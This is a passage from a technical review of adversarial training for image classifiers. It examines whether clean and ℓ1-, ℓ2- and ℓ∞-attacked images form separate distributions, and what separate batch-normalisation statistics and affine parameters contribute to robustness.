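In both rows the two attacked accuracies add up to 100%, and the theorem extends this to every possible classifier. When an input's strong feature points to the positive class and its weak features point to the negative class, it could be a positive example after the ℓ∞ attack or a negative example after the ℓ1 attack. These two cases are equally likely, and any answer is right in one and wrong in the other. The same is true of inputs with the two signals reversed. Every answer that raises accuracy under one attack therefore lowers it by the same amount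 under the other.

In this theorem's model, the two attacks produce identical distributions of inputs, so the theorem does not support treating them as separate domains. Under either attack, half of the inputs have a positive strong feature and negative weak ones, and the other half have the reverse. The attacks differ only in which label is correct for each kind of input. A gate that tried to tell the attacks apart would therefore be right half the time, and separate normalisation statistics would be the same as pooled ones. The difficulty is that the two attacks require the classifier to trust different features, and it cannot resolve this conflict because the input contains no information about which attack took place.

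Clean inputs, by contrast, are easy to tell from attacked ones. In the numerical example, the strong feature and the sum of the weak ones agree in about 95.6% of clean inputs and disagree in about 95.6% of attacked ones. Here the two-domain hypothesis is true and the multi-domain hypothesis is false. But each feature taken separately has the same mean and variance in clean and attacked data, so a layer that normalises one feature at a time would not benefit from separate statistics under either hypothesis.

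In this example, if a gate could identify the perturbation type, the classifier could use the strong feature against ℓ∞ and the weak ones against ℓ1, and would reach 97.7% on both. Tramèr and Boneh describe a similar case with real images from CIFAR-10, where they combined ℓ∞ attacks with small rotations and shifts, which leave black pixels along the edges. Sending images with black edges to one specialist network and the rest to another would give an average accuracy of about 77% across the two attacks. A single network trained on both attacks averaged 73.0%, so it hadn't learned this rule. Tramèr and Boneh add that such a router would not necessarily do well against an attacker who chooses the more effective attack for each image.

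Other toy models can favour the hypothesis. Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, prove that adversarial examples of different perturbation types form different distributions in a toy task. These results don't contradict each other, because they depend on the data and the attacks. A proof about one invented dataset, in either direction, therefore can't settle what happens with photographs.

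More recent work has kept the idea of conflicting objectives. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, took a network that already resisted ℓ∞ attacks, trained it briefly on one further attack at a time, and recorded how its accuracy changed against the others. Their 21 attacks included attacks bounded in each of the three norms, as well as fog, blur and similar distortions. Training on the norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most of the distortions, but training on most of the distortions reduced robustness to the norm-bounded attacks. The sum of the changes over all pairs was negative.

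Wang and colleagues explain this through the gradients of the training losses. Suppose a network has trained on one attack and now takes a step Δθ in its weights to train on a second. They show that the average loss over the two attacks won't rise, to a good approximation, if

$$\|\Delta\theta\|<\frac{2\,\|\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}},\qquad \psi<90^\circ.$$

Here R_avg is the average loss, ψ is the angle between its gradient and the gradient of the second attack's loss, and λ_max measures how sharply the average loss curves. If the two gradients point in very different directions, cos ψ is small and only tiny steps are safe. The condition does not include the distance between the distributions of attacked images.

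A distance is the same in both directions, so it couldn't explain the lopsidedness, which also appears outside fog and blur. In Croce and Hein's tests, ℓ1 training protected far better against ℓ2 attacks than ℓ2 training did against ℓ1 attacks.

### Why resisting ℓ1 and ℓ∞ can be enough

The proof of the multi-domain hypothesis treats ℓ2 as a separate domain. But a linear classifier that is robust to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations at the usual budgets is also robust to ℓ2 perturbations. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (Croce and Hein, 2019) gives the geometric reason.

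A linear classifier divides the space of images in two along a flat boundary. If it resists every ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbation of an image within set budgets, all the perturbed images lie on the same side. Their weighted averages, which make up their convex hull, also lie on that side, because a straight line between two points on one side of a flat boundary never crosses it. The classifier therefore also resists any ℓ2 perturbation that stays inside the hull, even one that exceeds both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets.

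Croce and Hein calculated exactly how large an ℓ2 ball fits inside the hull. When ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, the radius is √(ε₁ε∞). With the CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 and 0.03, the ratio is 400 and the radius is

$$\frac{12}{\sqrt{400}}=0.6,$$

which is more than the 0.5 that Liu and colleagues allow an ℓ2 attacker. (For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 the general formula gives about 0.614, slightly less than the 0.6178 that Croce and Hein later printed.)

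The dual norms lead to the same figure more directly. For any list of weights, the square of the Euclidean length is at most the sum of the absolute weights times the largest of them. It follows that

$$0.6\,\|w\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{\,12\max_i|w_i|\;\times\;0.03\,\|w\|_1\,}\;\le\;\max\big(12\max_i|w_i|,\;0.03\,\|w\|_1\big).$$

The left side is the most that an ℓ2 attack of size 0.6 can change the score, and the right side is the change made by the stronger of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. The two sides are equal for a classifier with 400 weights of 1 and no other nonzero weights, since all three attacks then change its score by 12. At the actual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the ℓ2 attack changes this classifier's score by only 10. For any classifier, the ℓ2 attack at that budget makes at most five-sixths of the change made by the stronger of the other two.

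So ℓ2-attacked images can have their own distribution without requiring any additional robustness from the classifier. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the hull argument concerns the classifier's decisions and the hypothesis concerns the statistics of its inputs. But it does show that, at least for linear models, a different distribution isn't enough to justify a separate branch for ℓ2.

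### Image bounds and non-linear classifiers

Both arguments ignore the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. This omission is most serious for ℓ1, because the best ℓ1 perturbation in the proof changes a single value by the whole budget of 12, and a value can change by at most 1. *Mind the box* contains the corrected solution, in which the attacker pushes the value with the largest weight all the way to 0 or 1, then does the same with the next largest, until the budget runs out. For an image of uniformly random values and a budget of 12, this changes more than 24 values on average.

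How far each value can move depends on its starting point, so the attack no longer shifts every clean image by the same vector, and the Wasserstein formulas involving ℓ1 no longer hold. The distributions surely still differ, but the real ℓ1 attack is less concentrated than the one in the proof, and so a little more like the other two. The bounds also affect the hull argument, because Croce and Hein state their theorem for complete balls, and a classifier that is robust only to the ℓ1 changes that fit inside the image range doesn't meet its conditions.

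Non-linearity matters more, because a classifier without a flat boundary can resist every ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbation within budget and still fail on a weighted average of two such perturbations. It is guaranteed to resist ℓ2 perturbations only up to the radius within which every perturbation fits at least one of the two budgets. Croce and Hein's formula puts that radius at about 0.22 on CIFAR-10, well short of 0.5, and the rest of the 0.6 comes from linearity.

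ReLU networks are a partial exception, because each divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. Croce and Hein extend their guarantee to perturbations that stay inside the image's region, and they designed a training method that enlarges these regions. The guarantees still cover only small changes, which Liu and colleagues put at about 0.1 in ℓ2 and 2/255 in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. For larger budgets, the hull argument is a rule of thumb, though a reasonably good one. When Croce and Hein varied the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ training budgets of a ResNet-18 while keeping the hull radius fixed, its ℓ2 robustness hardly changed.

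Tramèr and Boneh consider an attacker who mixes types, using part of the ℓ∞ budget and the remaining share of the ℓ1 budget on the same image. Such mixtures fill the convex hull of the two perturbation sets, so a linear classifier that resists both pure types also resists the mixtures. This does not hold for non-linear classifiers. In their toy model with somewhat different budgets, 1.5η for ℓ∞ and 3 for ℓ1, a non-linear classifier can keep at least 65% accuracy against an attacker who must choose one type per input, because it uses only the sign of the strong feature, which limits the damage from changing it. An attacker who uses two-thirds of the ℓ∞ budget and one-third of the ℓ1 budget can set both the strong feature and the means of the weak features to 0. This removes all information about the label, so every classifier falls to 50% accuracy.

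Trained networks seem to behave more like the linear case. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 network, trained with MAX on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, classified 61.1% of test images correctly when the attacker had to choose one type and 58.0% when the attacker could mix them. The drop is small, but mixtures still fit the multi-domain hypothesis poorly, because they belong to none of its domains and a gated network has no branch for them.

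The constant shift in Liu and colleagues' proof also depends on linearity. In a deep network, the gradient changes from one image to the next, and so does the best perturbation. There is still good reason to think that the types differ, because when Croce and Hein attacked normally trained networks, none of the adversarial examples from the ℓ1 attack fell within the ℓ∞ budget, and none from the ℓ∞ attack fell within the ℓ1 budget. But checking whether an example falls within a budget requires subtracting the clean image from the attacked one. A normalisation layer receives only the attacked image, and photographs differ from one another far more than any of these perturbations changes them.

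## Measurements inside trained networks

Researchers attack a trained deep network and record the resulting means and variances at each layer, because no formula gives the distribution of attacked images there.

### Plots of the running statistics

Later work builds on a plot by Xie and Yuille. It compares the running means and variances of the clean and adversarial branches of a ResNet-152 they had trained on ImageNet, using 20 channels picked at random from one block of layers. The branches differed clearly, with larger means and variances in the adversarial one. Both kinds of image had passed through the same convolutional filters, so Xie and Yuille read the gap as further support for two domains. They also took it as a sign that the network had not learned a single representation for both.

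Xie and Yuille compare their training with that of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Practitioners training these networks also keep real and generated images in separate mini-batches. When that training succeeds, the two kinds of image usually end up sharing one set of statistics, but the clean and adversarial statistics still differed at the end of Xie and Yuille's training.

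Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise with four branches in a VGG-16, an older and simpler type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10. The branches shared all the convolutional weights, and the researchers sent each mini-batch through the branch for its type by hand, without a gate. They plotted the running means and variances for 16 random channels of the third convolutional layer, and these differed visibly between the four branches. This plot is their main empirical support for the multi-domain hypothesis. Tareen and Yuan (2026), in *UNIFY*, still use a similar plot to argue for separate branches, though for five image datasets instead of types of attack.

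In an appendix, Liu and colleagues plot the same quantities at several depths for the VGG-16 and a WideResNet-28-10. They were surprised to find that the four branches were almost indistinguishable in the first layer. This fits poorly with their account, because their gates identify the perturbation type most accurately in that layer.

The small size of the perturbations helps explain the lack of a gap at the first layer. CIFAR-10's pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so their variance is about 0.0625. A perturbation that moves every value up or down by 0.03 has a variance of at most 0.0009. If it is unrelated to the image, it raises the total variance by about 1.4%, and a perturbation with the full ℓ2 budget of 0.5 raises it by only 0.13%. The first layer applies linear filters to these values. Unless a filter responds mainly to fine detail, its output will show a similarly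 small change, so any large gap has to develop deeper in the network.

### The effect of γ and β

The gap in the later layers could come from the perturbations, which may grow as they pass through the network, or from the branches themselves. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that the two branches in Xie and Yuille's plot also had different affine parameters, γ and β, which change the features the next layers receive.

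Suppose the same images pass through two branches. After standardising, the values in a given channel have mean 0 and variance 1 in both. A branch with γ = 1 and β = 0 passes on values with mean 0 and variance 1, while a branch with γ = 1.5 and β = 0.5 passes on values with mean 0.5 and variance 2.25. The next normalisation layer records different statistics in its two branches, although the images were identical.

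For the means, this can be written down exactly if we ignore the ReLU, the shortcuts in a ResNet and the padding at image edges. Let $w_{ji}$ be the total weight that channel j of the next layer gives to channel i of this one. The mean that the next layer records is

$$\mu_j=\sum_i w_{ji}\,(\gamma_i\cdot 0+\beta_i)=\sum_i w_{ji}\,\beta_i .$$

The formula no longer depends on the images, so two branches of this simplified network could have different stored means only if their values of β differed. In a real network, the ReLU makes the mean also depend on the shape of the distribution, and therefore on the images. But differences in γ and β still contribute to the gap, and a plot of the stored statistics can't show how much.

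To separate the two influences, Zhang and colleagues trained a two-branch ResNet-18 on clean and ℓ∞-attacked CIFAR-10 images. They then sent adversarial images through the clean branch and clean images through the adversarial branch until the running statistics settled, which gave them every combination of images and affine parameters.

| Images | With the clean branch's γ and β | With the adversarial branch's γ and β |
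|---|---|---|
| Clean | stored during training | recomputed |
| Attacked | recomputed | stored during training |

Xie and Yuille had compared the two sets of statistics stored during training, which differ in both the images and the values of γ and β. Within each column of this table, only the images change. In 20 random channels of an early layer, the two sets of statistics in each column were very close, while the two sets in each row were far apart. Zhang and colleagues also measured Wasserstein distances at every layer. With the adversarial branch's γ and β, the distance between the clean and adversarial statistics was always near zero, while the distances between the two branches' values of γ and β were always large.

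They then tested how much the source of the statistics affected accuracy. The figures below are for attacks with a budget of 8/255, and all rows use the same weights.

| Statistics | γ and β | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial branch, as stored | adversarial | 51.33 | 46.19 |
| Recomputed from clean images | adversarial | 51.75 | 46.55 |
| Clean branch, as stored | adversarial | 17.1 | 9.16 |
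| Clean branch, as stored | clean | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Recomputed from attacked images | clean | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The network was robust only with the adversarial γ and β, and with those it was equally robust whether the statistics came from clean or attacked images. The clean statistics behind the 17.1% in the middle row describe features shaped by the other branch's γ and β, so they don't fit the features they normalise here, and the result isn't evidence that clean statistics are harmful. At a budget of 16/255, recomputing the adversarial branch's statistics from clean images raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 22.51% to 24.40%.

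This is strong evidence against reading the original plot as a measurement of the images, but weaker evidence that the images themselves produce no gap. The adversarial branch was trained to classify clean and attacked images alike, which favors similar features for both. The clean branch is a better place to look for a gap because attacks fool it almost every time. But the distances for every layer come from the adversarial γ and β, and the plot that includes the clean branch comes from an early layer, before perturbations have grown much.

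The objection probably also applies to Liu and colleagues' plot. Each of their branches is a batch normalisation layer, which normally has its own γ and β, and two layers of branches come before the one they plotted. Only the first normalisation layer has no γ or β before it, so the images alone determine its statistics, and the four branches almost coincided there. This awkward finding fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation well, but it also fits the view that real differences between the types grow with depth. Both explanations predict a gap that appears only after the start of the network.

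Recomputing the statistics could decide between them. The experiment would send clean, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ images through the same branch and compare the results layer by layer, then repeat this for the other three branches. Zhang and colleagues used only ℓ∞ attacks, so they tested the two-domain hypothesis and did not measure the distances between norms. Their ℓ∞ result may not apply to ℓ1, because a few very large changes could affect a channel's variance differently from a small change to every pixel. Neither Liu and colleagues' plot nor Zhang and colleagues' results establish whether the perturbation types differ in their statistics.

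An independent measurement partly supports the idea that branches differ mainly in γ and β. In *DAT*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two branches, one for original images and their attacked versions, and the other for recombined images and their attacked versions. Recombining an image changes the strength of its frequencies (the amplitude) but keeps how they line up (the phase), which preserves most of the recognisable content. The branches had similar means and variances in all 20 normalisation layers, but their γ and β were far apart, especially in the early layers and the last one.

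Both branches processed clean and attacked images together, so comparing them doesn't directly measure the gap between clean and attacked images. The comparison also used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction and ignores their size. If one branch had exactly twice the other's variance in every channel, the similarity would still be 1. The comparison could therefore miss a general increase in means and variances, such as Xie and Yuille reported for adversarial images. This might also explain why the large differences in γ and β had so little visible effect on the later statistics, where we would expect some effect based on Zhang and colleagues' argument.

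### Comparisons between separately trained networks

Some comparisons change more than γ and β. In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained one ResNet-26 on clean ImageNet photographs and another on adversarial ones. They plotted the running mean and variance of every channel in the 15th layer of each network, and because the two sets of points clearly differed, they concluded that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions. But the networks had no weights in common, so the same images would have produced different statistics in each. The plot shows that adversarial training changes a network's internal signals, which would be true even if the two kinds of image had almost the same distribution.

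Liu and colleagues' Fourier maps have the same limitation. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from low frequencies, which vary slowly across the image, to high frequencies, which alternate from pixel to pixel. To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, the researchers add one pattern at a time to a set of test images and record the share that the network gets wrong. Each point on the map represents one frequency, and its colour shows that share.

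Liu and colleagues drew such maps for four ResNet-20s, using 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images for each. One network was trained normally, and the other three were each trained against a single norm. The networks were sensitive to different frequencies. The ℓ2-trained network was more sensitive to high frequencies and less sensitive to some low ones, while the ℓ∞-trained network was comparatively robust to middle frequencies. Liu and colleagues inferred that different perturbation types have different frequencies and may therefore come from different domains.

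The maps show that the choice of training attack affects what a network is sensitive to, which agrees with the uneven transfer of robustness between norms. They don't measure the frequencies of any ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbation, because the added patterns were the same for all four networks and only the weights differed. Testing the claim about inputs would have required attacking a single fixed network under each norm and comparing the frequency content of the resulting perturbations.

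### Attacked images and random noise

Zhang and colleagues did make a comparison within a single network, again for ℓ∞ only. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean images and measured how far its statistics moved when they attacked the images and, as a baseline, when they added random noise of the same size. The table gives the network's accuracy in each case.

| Size of change | Random noise (%) | ℓ∞ attack (%) |
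|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| 8/255 | 92.7 | 0.0 |
| 16/255 | 86.6 | 0.0 |

At a perturbation size of 16/255, the Wasserstein distance between clean and attacked statistics was about the same as the distance between clean and noisy ones, even though the attack destroyed the network's accuracy and the noise lowered it by only a few points. The size of the shift in means and variances is therefore a poor guide to how much a perturbation reduces accuracy.

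Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gap between clean and adversarial images is smaller than many people expect, and they recommend giving up the two-domain hypothesis as the reason for separate branches. Defenders of the hypothesis could answer that a gap as large as the one for noise still separates two domains. As Zhang and colleagues note, researchers who study corrupted photographs often treat noisy images as a separate domain. But if noisy images also count as a domain, the statistics don't single out adversarial images.

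An earlier experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, also worked with fixed networks, so no difference in γ or β could affect their comparison. They attacked the CIFAR-10 validation images and found that the statistics of the attacked mini-batches differed from those a ResNet-20 had stored in training. The same channels tended to differ in batch after batch, so this wasn't just sampling error. When they replaced the stored statistics with those of the attacked batch, without retraining, accuracy under PGD rose from 23.1% to 46.6% at a budget of 0.02. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 0.008, it rose from 4.4% to 19.0%.

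These figures are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' noise result, since both groups find that attacks shift the statistics of a normally trained network. The interpretation of the accuracy gain depends on how the attacker computed the perturbations. Replacing the statistics changes the network, and perturbations aimed at one network usually work less well on another. An attack aimed at the network with stored statistics would therefore be less effective after the replacement, even if the new statistics described the images no better. The benefit also varied with the architecture, and a VGG-16's accuracy under PGD rose only from 53.7% to 57.6%. In Zhang and colleagues' clean branch, statistics recomputed from attacked images gave no robustness, though that test used a larger perturbation budget and stored averages instead of batch statistics.

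Means and variances pool many images, so they can miss the effect of an attack. An attack can have a large effect on every image's features while moving the averages no further than noise does. It pushes each image in whatever direction misleads the network about that image, and opposite pushes cancel in an average, as they did between the two classes of the linear classifier. Measurements on individual images reveal more. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports how far the features of attacked and harmlessly altered images moved from those of the clean originals at each layer, across 12 combinations of dataset and network. Attacks amplified the change beyond the harmless reference far more often, and much of the amplification often occurred in a single step between two layers.

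### How well the gates identify the types

A gate also works on individual images and can combine evidence from many channels. Liu and colleagues report how often the gates in their networks labelled each kind of input correctly. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Network and gate | Clean (%) | ℓ1 (%) | ℓ2 (%) | ℓ∞ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, gate 1 | 79.7 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 84.8 |
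| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, gate 7 | 71.7 | 81.2 | 67.9 | 78.3 |
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, gate 8 | 65.2 | 74.5 | 67.2 | 75.7 |
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, gate 19 (last) | 62.7 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 69.4 |
| LeNet on MNIST, gate 1 | 96.7 | 78.2 | 92.3 | 98.6 |
| LeNet on MNIST, gate 2 (last) | 94.2 | 74.5 | 89.9 | 98.8 |

The CIFAR-10 figures are good evidence that these attacks produce different distributions. The first gate labels 85.2% of ℓ1 images as ℓ1. It labels 88.7% of ℓ2 images correctly, so it labels at most 11.3% of them as ℓ1. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to the same event, so for ℓ1 and ℓ2 images it must be at least 0.852 − 0.113, or about 0.74. The first gate is the most trustworthy one for this purpose because its input is the output of the first convolutional layer, before any branch has processed the types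 differently. The later gates receive features that have already passed through branches selected or weighted by type, so they may partly detect the effects of those branches.

This high accuracy can coexist with nearly identical first-layer statistics because the normalisation layer records only one mean and one variance per channel, whereas the first gate has two convolutional layers of its own and can detect fine local patterns. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike. Suppose pixel values have a variance of 0.0625 and neighbours have a correlation of 0.95. The difference between two neighbours then has a variance of 2 × 0.0625 × 0.05 = 0.00625. An ℓ∞ perturbation that moves each pixel up or down by 0.03 independently adds 2 × 0.0009 = 0.0018. This raises the variance of the difference by 29%, compared with 1.4% for the pixel values themselves, and an image contains thousands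 of such neighbouring pairs.

Liu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the gate's convolutional layers may detect differences that the running statistics miss. In their standard design, only the first gate has convolutional layers and the later ones are fully connected, so the first gate differs from the rest in design as well as depth. Averaged over the four kinds of input, accuracy is 85% at the first gate and 83% at the second, then falls to 66% at the last. Because all the gates from the second onward are of the same type, the change in design does not fully explain the decline with depth.

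The largest single drop is between gates 7 and 8, where the usual ResNet-20 layout first halves the resolution of its feature maps. This removes some of the fine detail that a gate could use, but the second halving, before gate 14, has no comparable effect. Liu and colleagues say that the features of the different types become more entangled in deeper layers. This is partly the purpose of the design, but the last gate is still right about two-thirds of the time, so a good deal of information about the type remains after all the earlier normalisation.

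On MNIST, the gates identify every kind of input except ℓ1 at least about 90% of the time. The larger budgets may make this easier, since the ℓ∞ attacker can change each pixel by 0.3, ten times as much as on CIFAR-10. LeNet is also much shallower, with only two gates, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of depth.

All of these accuracies are for ordinary PGD attacks, which tend to produce different patterns of change under each norm. The ℓ1 attack tends to make large changes to a few pixels, but the ℓ1 budget doesn't require this. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, capped the change to any single value without changing the ℓ1 budget. They tested three ℓ1 attacks on normally trained networks, in 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset. With caps of 32/255 or less, the attacks kept a median of 97%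 of their original success. The largest change in a typical perturbation fell by 80%, and the number of values that made up most of the perturbation nearly tripled.

In one of these cases, an attack on a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 had an ℓ1 budget of 4 and a cap of 8/255 on the largest change. It succeeded on 93.0% of the images the network had classified correctly, compared with 96.9% without the cap. The square of a perturbation's ℓ2 length is at most its ℓ1 length times its largest change, so these perturbations have an ℓ2 length of at most √(4 × 8/255) ≈ 0.35. They fit inside all three budgets Croce and Hein used for CIFAR-10, so a gate has no single correct type to assign to them.

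Shirian and colleagues did not test gates, and the caps had less predictable effects on adversarially trained networks, the kind that gated normalisation produces. Their result still suggests that a gate trained on standard ℓ1 attacks may have learned to recognise conspicuous single-pixel changes. If so, its accuracy would measure how distinctive the usual attack algorithms are, and it could classify an ℓ1 attack that spreads its changes more evenly as another type.

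## Training experiments that isolate what separate normalisation does

Measuring a network's normalisation statistics can't show whether pooling them does harm, so researchers have turned to training experiments. In the first, by Xie and Yuille on ImageNet, adding clean images to adversarial training cut robustness almost in half, and using separate normalisation branches for clean and adversarial images restored nearly all of the lost robustness.

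### How mixed training fails

The harm from mixing depends on the attack used in training, which took 30 steps in those runs. Xie and Yuille also trained with shorter attacks and again tested against 2,000-step attacks.

| Steps in the training attack | Attacked images only (%) | Both kinds, one branch (%) | Both kinds, two branches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2 | 20.9 | 38.3 |
| 20 | 38.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
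| 10 | 36.8 | 3.2 | 32.8 |
| 5 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 31.2 |

The advantage of two branches over one grows from 17 to 31 points as the training attack gets shorter. The two-domain hypothesis doesn't obviously explain this, since a weaker attack shouldn't make clean and attacked images harder to normalise together.

As the test attack was lengthened from 10 steps to 2,000, the accuracy of the one-branch network trained on both kinds of image kept falling, while the other two networks' accuracy levelled off. The one-branch network had learned to withstand short attacks but not long ones, possibly because training on clean images encourages a network to use features that a small perturbation can destroy. The network can keep using those features if it learns to resist the training attacks in another way, such as by recognising their typical patterns. A longer attack can then find perturbations without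 those patterns.

Batch normalisation also caused a problem unrelated to mixing. In the network trained only on attacked images, the running variances used in testing clearly differed from the mini-batch variances in some channels. Xie and Yuille therefore also used the running statistics during the last ten epochs of training. This raised the network's accuracy under attack from 39.2% to 42.2%, and the two-branch network's by less, from 38.3% to 39.9%. Wu and Johnson later froze the statistics for the last 20 of 100 epochs in ordinary image classification. This helped greatly when each set of statistics came from only two images, but hurt slightly when the batches were large.

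### Exchanging the statistics

If a network needs statistics that match the images it is processing, using mismatched ones throughout training should harm it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and ℓ∞ attacks. In their first experiment, they trained the weights only on attacked images, but the layers normalised these with the mean and variance of clean images, which passed through the network only to supply those statistics. The network became about as robust as one that normalised attacked images with their own statistics.

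They then swapped the statistics in hybrid training, so that attacked images used the clean statistics and clean images used the adversarial ones. The figures are for a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| Training on both kinds of image | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two branches, matching statistics | 61.84 | 31.67 | 22.51 |
| Two branches, exchanged statistics | 59.56 | 31.25 | 22.40 |
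| One branch, pooled statistics | 93.70 | 29.86 | 0.48 |

Exchanging the statistics made almost no difference. If either set works for attacked images, it is hard to see why an average of the two should reduce accuracy under AutoAttack to 0.48%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that something else about the two branches must explain their robustness.

The one-branch network failed in the same way as Xie and Yuille's. It was only two points behind the two-branch network under a ten-step PGD attack, but AutoAttack broke it almost completely. Its clean accuracy of 93.70% was also about what a ResNet-18 achieves without adversarial training, and it was nearly as vulnerable as such a network.

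This may explain the exceptions that Xie and Yuille listed, in which networks on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 stayed robust with one branch. At a budget of 8/255, Zhang and colleagues' one-branch network scored 49.75% under PGD, against 51.33% for two branches. Judged by PGD alone, it would look like another exception, but under AutoAttack it scored 7.03%, against 46.19% for two branches.

### Separate statistics or separate parameters

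A second branch gives every normalisation layer another set of statistics and another scale γ and shift β. Zhang and colleagues tested these additions separately by training one design with pooled statistics but a separate γ and β for clean and attacked images, and another with separate statistics but a single γ and β.

| Statistics | γ and β | Set used in testing | Clean, 8/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) | Clean, 16/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 16/255 (%) |
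|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | shared | the only one | 88.06 | 7.03 | 93.70 | 0.48 |
| Separate | separate | adversarial | 82.77 | 46.19 | 61.84 | 23.14 |
| Pooled | separate | adversarial | 81.86 | 44.63 | 60.02 | 23.43 |
| Separate | shared | adversarial | 85.49 | 42.96 | 55.91 | 10.64 |
| Separate | shared | clean | 89.22 | 42.95 | 86.35 | 0.00 |

(Zhang and colleagues give the two-branch network 23.14% under AutoAttack at the larger budget in this comparison and 22.51% elsewhere, so differences of less than a point mean little.)

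At 8/255, using separate γ and β recovers 96% of the gain from two full branches, and using separate statistics recovers 92%. These add up to far more than 100%, so either can largely substitute for the other. At 16/255, using separate γ and β recovers the whole gain, while using separate statistics recovers less than half.

The results for γ and β are similar on ImageNet. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, trained a ResNet-50 on clean and attacked images with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. With one ordinary normalisation branch, the model's accuracy under attack fell to almost zero by the end of training. With two branches, it was above 34%. Pooling the statistics while keeping γ and β separate gave the same result.

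These experiments refute the claim that a network needs separate statistics to be robust after hybrid training. They don't, by themselves, show that pooling is harmless, because a separate γ and β can undo it. Write μ and σ for the pooled mean and standard deviation, and μ_k and σ_k for those of images of kind k. Suppose the network learns

$$\gamma_k=\frac{\gamma\,\sigma}{\sigma_k},\qquad \beta_k=\beta+\frac{\gamma\,(\mu-\mu_k)}{\sigma_k}.$$

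The layer's output for that kind of image is then

$$\gamma_k\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta_k=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}+\beta,$$

which is exactly what a layer with separate statistics and a shared γ and β would compute. A network with its own γ and β for each kind of image can do everything that separate statistics allow, and more.

Two other findings make it unlikely that the networks use γ and β mainly in this way. The branches of Zhang and colleagues' full two-branch network learned very different values of γ and β even though their statistics were already separate, which left no pooling to undo. In the exchange experiment, statistics from the wrong kind of image did no harm.

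Even when γ and β are shared, separate statistics give each kind of image its own linear function, with slope γ/σ_k and offset β − γμ_k/σ_k. So when separate statistics help, it may be because the network can treat the two kinds of image differently, rather than because it normalises each kind more accurately.

Even so, the result at 8/255 is the best evidence in these experiments that pooling does harm. Changing only the statistics raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 7.03% to 42.96%, at the budget that most CIFAR-10 studies use. More surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that the same network with its clean statistics classified 89.22% of clean images and 42.95% of attacked ones correctly. It therefore beat the one-branch network on both counts, without a branch having to be chosen for each image. The benefit must have come from training, because both sets of statistics gave the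 same robustness in testing. The benefit disappeared at 16/255, where the network had no robustness with its clean statistics.

### Swaps after training

When Zhang and colleagues swapped statistics between the branches of a trained network, it was robust only with the adversarial γ and β, and only if the statistics fitted those parameters. The pattern was the same at the larger budget of 16/255, where inserting the clean branch's stored statistics into the adversarial branch cut its accuracy under AutoAttack from 22.51% to 9.80%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that γ and β determine whether the network is robust at inference.

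This holds only if the rest of the network has already learned from attacked images. Xie and Yuille took a network trained only on attacked images and briefly retrained its normalisation layers on clean ones, which raised its clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. When they retrained the normalisation layers of an ordinary network on attacked images, its accuracy under attack was 0%. In this test, retraining the normalisation layers adapted robust filters to clean images but couldn't make fragile filters robust, so γ and β probably select among features that the shared filters provide.

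### Networks that pool nothing

If pooled statistics are the problem, normalising each image separately should avoid it. Layer normalisation computes the mean and variance over all channels and positions of a single image's features. Group normalisation does the same within groups of channels, and instance normalisation within each channel. None of these methods combines information from different images, so clean and attacked images cannot distort each other's statistics.

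Xie and Yuille's result with group normalisation fits this prediction well. Their network, trained on both clean and attacked images, reached 67.5% accuracy on clean images, 39.5% under 500 PGD steps and 39.0% under 2,000. It was as robust as a network trained only on attacked images, and its clean accuracy was five percentage points higher.

In Rebuffi and colleagues' ResNet-50, by contrast, neither group normalisation nor layer normalisation prevented the collapse. Accuracy under attack swung up and down during training and finished at or near zero. Using separate γ and β for clean and attacked images prevented the collapse with both methods, as it had with batch normalisation.

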